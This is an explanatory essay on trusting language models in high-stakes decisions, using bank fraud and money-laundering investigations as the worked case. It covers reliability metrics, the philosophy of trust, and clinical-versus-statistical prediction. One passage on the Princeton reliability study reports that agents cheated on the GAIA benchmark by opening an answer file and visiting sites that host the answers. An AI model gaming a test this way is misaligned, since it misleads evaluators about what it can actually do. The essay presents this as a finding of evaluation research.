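# Whether language models can be trusted with complex reasoning in high-stakes decisions

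## How a fraud case is decided, and the argument about language models

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much office work consists of reading documents and writing conclusions, so language models can now do parts of jobs that earlier software could not. Some of those jobs involve serious decisions about people, such as whether to freeze a bank account, which patient to treat first, or whether a family keeps its benefits. A common argument is that language models reason too unreliably for these decisions, while older software handles its narrower tasks well, so anyone building a system for making these decisions should divide the work accordingly.

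Fraud and money-laundering cases are a good test of that argument because banks automated the first half of the work long ago, while people still do much of the second half. In *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, Shen and Kurshan (2020) date machine learning in fraud detection to the 1990s but describe the later stages as largely manual. The whole sequence, from incoming data to a decision about someone, is a decision pipeline.

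### From payment to alert

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes five layers of control on card payments, such as a €600 purchase from an online electronics shop. The layers are modelled on the system of an industrial partner. The first is the terminal, where software checks the PIN (if there is one), the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. The second is a set of blocking rules, which are fixed conditions that people write and ordinary software executes. The partner's real rules are confidential, but an invented example refuses any internet purchase from an unsecured website. According to *RIFF* (2024), a paper on generating fraud rules automatically, a system usually has tens to hundreds of rules.

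Both layers run within milliseconds, before the bank authorises the payment, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*. If they refuse a genuine payment, the customer goes without the goods and the shop loses the sale, so designers want blocking rules that are almost never wrong. If they let a fraudulent payment through, the later layers may still catch it, but the bank has authorised it by then, and blocking the card mainly prevents the next fraud.

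Software then compares the €600 purchase with the cardholder's record: average spending, number of purchases that day, and place of the last purchase. Investigators write scoring rules for this comparison, such as one that gives a fraud score of 0.95 when the previous purchase was on another continent less than an hour earlier. A classifier, which is a statistical model that learns from labelled past cases, uses the same data to give each new case a score or category. Because nobody writes its rules, it can pick up combinations that no investigator has thought of, but investigators also can't correct it by hand.

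Gradient-boosted trees are the usual classifier for tables of transaction data. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions (is the amount above €500? is the shop new to this customer?). Boosting builds many small trees in turn, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Shen and Kurshan also tried a neural network but settled on XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, which scored each payment from 1 to 99. Banks arrange the layers in different ways. In the system that *ARMS* (2020) describes, the classifier comes first, and the rules then use its score to accept the payment, decline it or raise an alert.

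An alert is a transaction or account that a rule or classifier has flagged for someone to examine. The number of alerts depends on the score threshold. If the bank sets it too high, fraud goes through without an alert. Setting it too low sends genuine customers needless warnings and gives staff more alerts than they can work through. Shen and Kurshan say that the alerts a bank drops when staff are overloaded can amount to well over 30% of its processing capacity.

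If the bank misses a fraudulent payment and the cardholder doesn't dispute it, the bank eventually counts it as genuine and trains the next classifier on it, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain. Partly to find frauds the classifier misses, alert systems also send analysts a random sample of payments regardless of score. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice routine.

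### From alert to outcome

Triage is the quick first decision to close an alert, watch it or send it for full investigation. In card fraud, the customer often settles an alert by answering a message from the bank, and specialists handle the alerts that go unanswered. In money laundering, the customer is the suspect, so analysts can't rely on the customer's answer and must review the alerts themselves. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) calls triage the busiest point of human decision in the anti-money-laundering pipeline.

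Escalating an alert needlessly wastes an analyst's time, but wrongly closing one may end the matter for good. Overloaded staff are prone to the second mistake. The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen (2018) quotes a 2012 US penalty against HSBC Bank USA. The bank's understaffed alerts department had let thousands of alerts pile up, and its staff often cleared alerts without adequate review.

Suppose the cardholder does not answer and the €600 payment goes to an investigator. The investigator pulls the account's history, looks for activity that is unusual for the cardholder, decides what to check next and writes up the evidence. Developers now propose language models for this stage, usually as agents, which choose their own next steps and use tools such as database queries. Some banks already use them. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that one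 Omaha bank says agents halve the time needed to research an alert.

Shuster and colleagues built such a system from several cooperating agents. In their example, a purchase is made 500 miles from the cardholder's home. A planning agent decides to check where the card has been used in the past week. A second agent writes code that fetches the purchases and maps them, and a third examines the map and finds two clusters, one near home and one near the suspicious purchase. The clusters don't settle the question, so the planner orders another round. The planner stops when further inquiry seems unlikely to change its assessment, and a last agent can then classify the payment as fraudulent or legitimate. The agent in *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark of real money-laundering incidents on blockchains, follows a simpler loop. It starts from a few clues, chooses a query, examines the transactions returned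 and chooses another query, until it submits an answer.

Many designs add retrieval, in which software fetches relevant documents or past cases and places them in the model's input before it answers. In the system of Torres and colleagues, these include the bank's policies, the customer's file and notes on earlier cases, each with an identifier that the model must cite. This precaution matters because managers, lawyers and police act on the investigator's report and few of them will go back to the raw transactions, so a mistake at this stage can affect their decisions too.

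The disposition is the recorded outcome of the case, such as closed, account blocked or reported to the authorities. For a card payment, the investigator can usually check it by phoning the cardholder, who confirms or denies the purchase. Investigators can't check a money laundering case this way. US banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that money laundering or another crime may be involved. A person or committee decides, and the bank has 30 days to file once its review has found the activity suspicious. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is law enforcement's job. The US regulators' examination manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to look mainly at the bank's process rather than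 at individual decisions. Guidance encourages but does not require banks to record why they chose not to report, according to Doeren Mayhew's *Suspicious Activity Governance*. A wrongly closed case may therefore leave little record for anyone to check.

A wrong block can leave an innocent customer without access to money. Customers also often bear the losses from missed fraud. In the European Economic Area in 2024, users bore around 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), because so many scams trick the victim into authorising the payment.

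The last stage is appeal. A cardholder can call the bank about a blocked payment or dispute a fraudulent one on the statement. A customer whom a US bank has reported for suspected money laundering can't appeal in this way, because the bank is not allowed to tell anyone involved that the report exists. A mistaken report therefore stands unless the bank or the authorities discover the mistake themselves. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) lists appeals among the least developed topics in research on language models in this kind of work.

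### Why most alerts are false

Four measures describe how well a classifier flags fraud, and an invented example can illustrate them all. A bank receives 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its classifier flags 800 of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 genuine payments, producing 4,995 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
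| Genuine | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly fraud before any test, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of true fraud that gets flagged: 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly fraud: 800 of 5,795, or 13.8%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

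$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.138 \times 0.8}{0.138 + 0.8} \approx 0.24$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy is much less useful, because this classifier is correct on about 99.5% of payments, while a program that flagged nothing would be correct on about 99.9%.

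The low precision comes mostly from the base rate. In the card data that Shen and Kurshan used, 1.63% of transactions were fraudulent. At that rate, a classifier with the same recall and the same 0.5% false-alarm rate would reach a precision of about 73%. Fraud can be much rarer in real payment streams. The EU's banking regulator, EBA (2025), puts fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024 at about 0.002% of the value of payments, or €4.2 billion. The share by number may differ, but if it were also 0.002%, or one payment in 50,000, precision in the example would drop to about 0.3%.

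At 13.8% precision, the bank cannot act on the alerts without checking them. If it blocked all 5,795 payments, it would refuse about six genuine ones for every fraud it stopped. If it ignored the alerts, the classifier would be useless. It could raise the threshold, which generally improves precision but lowers recall. Otherwise someone has to investigate, which would take 966 hours assuming ten minutes an alert, an optimistic figure for complicated cases. *RIFF* notes that fraud teams often limit alerts to what their analysts can handle. The law is stricter for money laundering, and FFIEC has examiners verify that banks do not base the number of alerts solely on their existing staff.

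### The argument in steps

The case against giving this work to language models runs as follows.

1. Rules and classifiers do structured tasks dependably. These are tasks with fixed inputs, a fixed set of answers and labelled examples to learn and test from.
2. Language models do open-ended reasoning undependably. Here the investigator must decide case by case what counts as relevant evidence and when to stop looking.
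3. In high-stakes decisions, an error that nobody notices is costly.
4. So language models should not make the open-ended judgement in such decisions, or should make it only under limits.

Step 1 matches what the industry recommends. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, favours rules for well-defined risks and classifiers where clear past examples exist, according to RegTech Analyst's *Wolfsberg calls for smarter suspicious activity monitoring*. Step 1 also partly matches practice. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the FSB, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes banks as quick to use traditional AI for fraud detection and more cautious with core financial decisions. But the Wolfsberg Group also wants other methods for criminal behaviour that nobody has seen before, for which a classifier has no labelled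 examples.

On step 2, Torres and colleagues list the usual complaints that a language model writing freely may invent facts, cite poor sources and give explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. The length of the work adds to the risk, because an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and err at any of them. *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, in The Asian Banker, highlights this point from the same FSB report. However, there is little evidence from real operations either way. Gabani examined 18 sources on language models in fraud and investigation, and none reported calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

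Step 3 is hard to dispute, though it applies more strongly at some stages of the pipeline than at others. Cardholders will often complain when a card payment is wrongly labelled, but a wrongly closed laundering alert may never be noticed.

Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps alone. Even if step 2 is entirely true, classifiers still cannot do the open-ended part. In the example, the classifier has already scored all 5,795 flagged payments, and they need investigating because its scores could not separate the 800 from the 4,995. Without the language model, either people do that work or nobody does, and the HSBC case is an example of people with too many alerts doing it badly. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the people a bank can hire would investigate better, at the volume it faces, than a language model would, whether or not they supervised it. Step 4 also offers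 two conclusions, a ban and a set of limits, and evidence good enough to support the limits may fall well short of supporting a ban.

Given this gap, there are three positions on how much the model should do. Torres and colleagues would have it only assist an analyst, by gathering evidence and drafting reasons. Others would let it decide within limits, like the commercial agent in FinTech Global's *AI agent speeds up fraud alert reviews* (2026), which works through fraud alerts and passes the inconclusive ones to people. The most ambitious position is to give it whole cases. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* describes agents that handle investigations from alert to closure under human oversight, and argues that AI that only supports investigators raises their productivity by 15 to 20 percent.

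## What it means to trust one part of a decision system

The bank has to rely on some of a language model's work, whether the model only assists an investigator, decides within limits or handles whole cases. People usually call this trusting the model, but part of what trust means between people does not apply to a component of a decision pipeline.

### Trusting a person and relying on a component

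In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. People can also rely on each other without counting on goodwill. After someone poisons food in a shop, customers may stop trusting their fellow shoppers but still rely on the new security guards to deter poisoners. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them.

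By this standard, a bank can trust an investigator, who might betray it by closing alerts unread, but it can only rely on a classifier. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, but they disagree about what that factor is. Critics of Baier point out that we trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). This leaves open whether a language model counts as such an agent. Everyday speech is looser, and people readily say that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route (Viehoff 2023).

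The bank does not have to settle this dispute, because an investigator who means well can still miss half the fraud. For any component, human or not, the bank needs evidence that it performs a stated task well enough under stated conditions, and that evidence is enough to justify relying on it.

Such evidence can't easily replace trust between people in one respect. Baier observes that someone who trusts usually leaves the other person some discretion and expects them to pick up its limits. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple, for example, has overstepped even if she meant well. An agent that picks its own database queries has some discretion, unlike a rule, so the bank must write down the limits and test whether the agent stays within them. But software is easier to monitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, beyond some point, the more one person monitors another,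 the less they trust them. A bank can log every step of a program without that drawback.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The evidence may no longer apply after a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow, and the affected parts must then be retested. A bank can therefore check the claim that a classifier caught 80% of card fraud and flagged 0.5% of genuine payments last quarter, but not the claim that the classifier "is reliable". The first claim does not extend to bank transfers.

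A system's reliability can depend heavily on the conditions in which it is used. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for diagnosing cancer patients and choosing their treatment. It succeeded in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

### Whether a good track record is enough

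Some philosophers think that good performance can justify believing a program's output even if nobody can follow how the program produced it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this view for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than a person could check. Under their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives true results most of the time. The idea adapts Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, which he illustrated with an espresso machine. A good cup from a bad machine is luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup today, we can expect it to probably make another tomorrow without looking inside it.

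Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: tests of the program against its mathematical model and against the world, agreement between differently built models, the history of methods that worked or failed, and expert knowledge. They also ask for reasons to trust the tests themselves. A simulation of how neighbourhoods segregate, for example, is worthless if a faulty random number generator sets the starting positions. They admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

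So even in computational reliabilism, reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", as Durán writes in his later work on machine learning. He illustrates this with a notorious classifier. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to separate people convicted of crimes or wanted by police from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC. Durán reads this as 95% of faces correctly classified, but AUC measures ranking. Given one photograph from each group, the network scored the convicted or wanted person as more criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs.

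Durán still denies that the output justifies believing that anyone is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network's designers had no sound theory connecting these to the shape of a face. He would therefore look for evidence, besides technical performance, that the design draws on real knowledge of the subject and that the wider community has debated, tested and replicated the results.

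The rival view is that justification requires transparency, which means showing how the program's internal workings led to the output. Durán objects that justifying an output by pointing to the functions that produced it is circular. But he concedes in a footnote that an explanation might reveal that the network ignored everything relevant to crime. This concession matters more than he suggests, because finding out what the network responds to would help where more testing falls short. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out differences in lighting and clothing, but more tests on photographs from the same sources could not exclude every other difference between the two sets.

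How much a bank can rely on a model's track record depends on the kind of case. For card payments, the record can be strong evidence because cardholders can say whether they made a payment. In money laundering cases, it mostly measures agreement with earlier investigators, and a model could agree with them 95% of the time and repeat all their mistakes. The bank therefore has to rely more on the model's reasons in these cases, provided those reasons actually produced the answer.

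Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. They also count abstaining as a success when a system does so because its evidence is incomplete. This standard makes sense for a written report that police may act on, since invented evidence does damage there even if the suspect is guilty. It makes less sense for a score that only ranks alerts.

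Believing an output is also different from acting on it. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a paper that applies computational reliabilism to medicine and concludes that physicians should stay involved, because a justified belief in the output may not be enough to justify acting on it. A bank may be justified in believing that a payment is 60% likely to be fraud, but whether it should block the payment depends on how much blocking a legitimate payment or allowing a fraudulent one would harm the customer and the bank.

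### What to measure

In engineering, reliability traditionally means the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition does not yet transfer to language model agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure for them and neither the range of demands on them nor their operating conditions are fixed. A bank is somewhat better placed because its alert queue determines which cases the agent handles and the bank controls the agent's tools, but failure in a money-laundering case is still hard to define.

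The Princeton team instead drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and measured several properties separately. The familiar one is accuracy, the share of tasks done correctly. The others describe how failures are distributed and how bad they are.

**Consistency** means giving the same result when the same case is run again. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its runs at a task, the variance of its results is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives $1-4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. Outcome consistency is the average over all $T$ tasks:

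$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time at every one. The formula in the Princeton team's preprint gave any task with mixed results a zero, but a task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36. The preprint's figures are therefore not comparable with the current scores, which are published online in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* along with an explanation of the correction. The team also measures whether the agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money.

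**Robustness** means performing equally well when wording, format or tools change in ways that should not matter. The score is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. If an agent gets 80% of cases right, but only 72% when someone rewords the instructions, its robustness to rewording is 0.9.

To score **calibration**, the team sorts tasks into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with its success rate $\bar{y}_b$, weighting each bin by its number of tasks $n_b$ out of $N$:

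$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b|$$

An agent that reports 90% confidence on every alert but gets only 55% right scores 0.65. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every alert and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but the bank can't use its confidence to choose which alerts to send to a person. For that, the bank needs discrimination, the probability that the agent reports higher confidence on a randomly chosen alert it gets right than on a randomly chosen alert it gets wrong. This is the AUC measure used in the face study, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

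**Severity of failure** is how much harm an agent does when it goes wrong. The team records how often an agent breaks a constraint, such as a requirement to verify a customer's identity, and weights each violating task at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst violation. The risk is the frequency of violations multiplied by their average weight. One grave violation in 100 tasks therefore counts the same as mild violations in four, although the grave one might do a customer far more harm, for example by wrongly emptying an account. The team keeps safety out of its overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster.

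### Two agents that are right equally often

Suppose two agents each review 1,000 alerts and decide whether each flagged payment is fraudulent. Both are right 90% of the time. Agent A gets the same 100 alerts wrong and the other 900 right every time it runs, while Agent B has a one in ten chance of getting any given alert wrong on each run.

Agent A's consistency is 1.0 because $p$ is either 0 or 1 on every alert. Agent B's is $(2\times0.9-1)^2=0.64$. A customer who asked Agent B to review an alert again might get a different answer on the same facts, which is hard to defend in a decision about someone's account.

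But Agent B is much easier to improve. The bank can run it five times on each alert and take the majority verdict. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

$$10(0.9)^3(0.1)^2+5(0.9)^4(0.1)+(0.9)^5\approx0.991$$

so about nine of the 1,000 alerts would still come out wrong. The same vote does nothing for Agent A, which would make the same 100 mistakes five times over.

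Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless consider an agent like A more manageable, because engineers can find its weak cases and put safeguards around them. But a high consistency score isn't enough by itself, because this works only if the 100 alerts have something recognisable in common, such as payments to one kind of shop. Otherwise, the bank can't tell which verdicts to doubt, and any fraudster who discovers the pattern can use it every time.

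Real agents fail in both ways. The data company Toloka, in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, reports that upgrading the model or its reasoning setting fixes many intermittent failures, but that 93% to 99% of the tasks an agent always fails remain unsolved after an upgrade. Voting has limits too. If an agent gets a yes-or-no question right only 40% of the time, the majority answer from five independent runs is right 32% of the time.

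Short tests also overstate the consistency of an agent like B. With five runs per alert, its measured consistency would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, because a few runs often agree by chance. Even an agent that decided by tossing a coin would average 0.2.

### The Princeton results

The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The team used 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. GAIA is more open-ended, with 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

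Each agent attempted each task five times, with the model's deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. The team also wrote five rewordings of each task, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model judged the violations.

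Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. These two and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the newest models on the tracker. It has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or anything later, so it can't show whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has since closed.

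Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and narrow range of valid actions make consistent behaviour easier, but they say the benchmarks' difficulty or how they ran the tests may also explain the difference. Two benchmarks are too few to tell which explanation is right. The comparison also can't show that classifiers are more reliable than language models, because language model agents did both sets of tasks.

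Four of the tracker's 15 agents show how loosely the measures go together:

| Rank by overall reliability | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The least accurate agent is among the more consistent because it fails so regularly. The most accurate one, at 80%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguishes its successes from its failures. For a bank that wants to pass only the doubtful cases to people, this is the most worrying number in the table. Calibration has improved in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA.

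Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording the instructions sharply reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The newest models broke far fewer constraints on τ-bench, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which would be a problem for a bank.

The team also found that agents had been able to cheat on GAIA. The agents could access a file containing the answers, and in many cases they went straight to websites that host them. The team has since closed these routes. A high accuracy score could not have revealed the problem, which is a practical reason to inspect how a system works even if one accepts that performance is what ultimately matters.

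There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the overall reliability score. It gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability (which combines calibration with discrimination). It also weights the parts of consistency equally, so a swing in computing costs lowers the score as much as a comparable swing in verdicts. Robustness is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, so a third of the score has little room to rise. Some of the slow progress may therefore come from how the team built the score. The team accepts that its choices are subjective and invites users to change the weights. It also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might give different results.

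A more basic objection is that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. In their post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that unpredictable errors in autonomous, high-stakes work would be tolerable only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that language model agents are on course to reach that level. On the 5,795 alerts in the earlier example, 99% accuracy would leave about 58 errors and 99.9% about six. But the post gives no evidence that human investigators reach 99.9%, and a bank choosing between investigators and agents should hold both to the same standard.

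Finally, varied paths may be harmless. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which lowers their score. If an agent checks a cardholder's travel history before the shop on one run and after it on the next, and reaches the same correct verdict, the customer is unaffected. Trying different routes may even help an agent get past an unexpected obstacle. The team lets users leave this measure out. A bank investigating money laundering might want to keep it, because US examiners look mainly at the bank's process, and a process that changes from run to run is harder to audit.

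## How structured tasks differ from open-ended ones

Structured and open-ended tasks differ in five properties, and a task can have some of them without the others. The argument about language models makes this sound like a single distinction, in which rules and classifiers should handle structured tasks and language models should be expected to fail at open-ended ones.

A task has fixed inputs if every case arrives with the same fields, such as amount, shop and time. It has fixed answers if the outcome must come from a short list. Ground truth is available if someone eventually learns the right answer. The population is stable if next month's cases resemble the ones used to build and test the system. The standard is agreed if competent people who knew all the facts would reach the same verdict. Scoring card payments is among the most structured tasks in fraud work, but even there the population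 is unstable because fraudsters change their methods.

### Problems and rules with open edges

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, denied that there is any real boundary. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, started from six requirements that people had proposed for a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
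2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. It can represent every move it might make or consider.
4. It can represent any knowledge it might acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's picture of the effects is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

Hardly any problem meets all six criteria. In chess the best move is well defined in principle, but finding it takes far too much computation, so a program picks the move that scores best on an approximate formula. An architect starts a house with few requirements and discovers most of them along the way, but designing the heating soon becomes an ordinary problem with a target temperature and a known heat loss. Simon calls such problems well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

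A fraud investigation also involves both kinds of task. Fetching a card's purchases from the past week is a structured task, but it is an open-ended one to decide that the past week is the relevant period, or that two clusters of purchases on a map don't settle whether there was fraud.

Simon concluded that AI could handle ill-structured problems with the kinds of processes it already had, provided it could bring in new goals and information as the work went on. If he was right, nothing in principle stops a language model from investigating, but a bank can't infer from this how well any particular model does it.

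Even a written rule leaves some cases open. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. In a 1958 article quoted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, he described a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He later called this open texture, and in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and until an unforeseen case arises, they haven't fully decided what they want. For example, lawmakers who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have weighed quiet against children's pleasure in electric toy cars.

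Lon Fuller thought Hart conceded too little. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller held that a rule's wording can never settle a case by itself. His counterexample was a truck mounted in the park as a war memorial.

Hart notes that where cases vary too much for a precise rule, the law often uses a variable standard, such as "due care", and courts work out later what it requires. The US duty to report suspicious transactions combines a precise rule with a variable standard. Ordinary software can check whether a transaction reaches $5,000. The bank's having "reason to suspect" a crime is a variable standard, which some transactions clearly meet and others clearly don't, with many in between.

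### Formulas against experts

The argument for keeping people in charge depends on the assumption that they would judge better than a machine. Psychologists have tested a version of that assumption for about a century. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) contrasts a clinical method, in which people think informally about a case and sometimes discuss it, with a mechanical one, such as an equation.

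In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted whether Illinois prisoners would violate parole by giving each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, and adding up the scores. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares his predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. Burgess's method was right for 86% of the men it expected to keep to their parole and 51% of those it expected to violate it. The figures were 85% and 30% for one psychiatrist and 80% and 51% for the other, and both could set aside men they were uncertain about.

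In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons of formulas with expert judgment and found that formulas were seldom worse and often much better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such comparisons. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 46%, the two were about equally accurate in 48%, and experts were substantially more accurate in about 6%. A 2006 analysis of 48 comparisons, which Recht also cites, favoured formulas in 52% and experts in 10%.

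The formula doesn't even have to be a good one. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) examines linear models, which multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes, while an improper one uses weights chosen another way, such as equal weights once the factors are on the same scale.

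At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave the same students, though this figure is based on only 23 students. An equally weighted combination of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings. In another study, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly.

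Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated each case's overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the doctors' coded features did.

Recht adds a mathematical reason. Suppose that 1,000 alerts look identical in the bank's data and 140 of them are fraud. A forecaster who has only that data must give them all the same probability $p$. If the penalty is the squared gap between $p$ and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 otherwise), the average penalty is

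$$0.14(1-p)^2+0.86p^2$$

which is smallest at $p=0.14$, the observed rate. The same holds for every group of identical-looking cases, so once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average, the best prediction is a statistic. Recht calls this a rigged game. The formula can still lose if the past rates are a poor guide to future ones.

Meehl's claim covers only questions with a few possible answers, where the expert and the statistical method have the same data. He thought expertise was essential for open-ended questions. His evidence therefore bears more on triage, where an analyst picks one of three outcomes, than on the investigation that follows. It also doesn't directly support the use of language models. A model that reads a file and gives a verdict is more like a psychiatrist forming an overall impression than like Burgess's table, even though it is software, unless someone has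 fitted its verdicts to past outcomes.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person may notice something a formula misses. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A person would lower the forecast to nearly zero, while a formula with no input for injuries would stay at 90%. A bank might face the same problem if a customer died last week and a new transfer from their account gets a low fraud score because it fits their habits.

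The bank can add a field for deaths so that the classifier takes them into account, but it can't add fields for facts that nobody has thought of. An investigator can act on such a fact when it turns up, and so can a language model that reads the account notes. This is one of the better reasons for using a language model.

Experts who freely override a formula tend to do worse than the formula. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and gets 90 of 100 cases right. An expert who reverses 20 of them at random will, on average, make 18 right answers wrong and two wrong answers right, so accuracy falls to 74%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks. Overrides based on a decisive fact the formula lacks, such as a person's broken leg, easily meet that condition, but most overrides based on hunches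 don't.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than chance. According to the working-paper version, the remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so some judges do have useful information the algorithm lacks.

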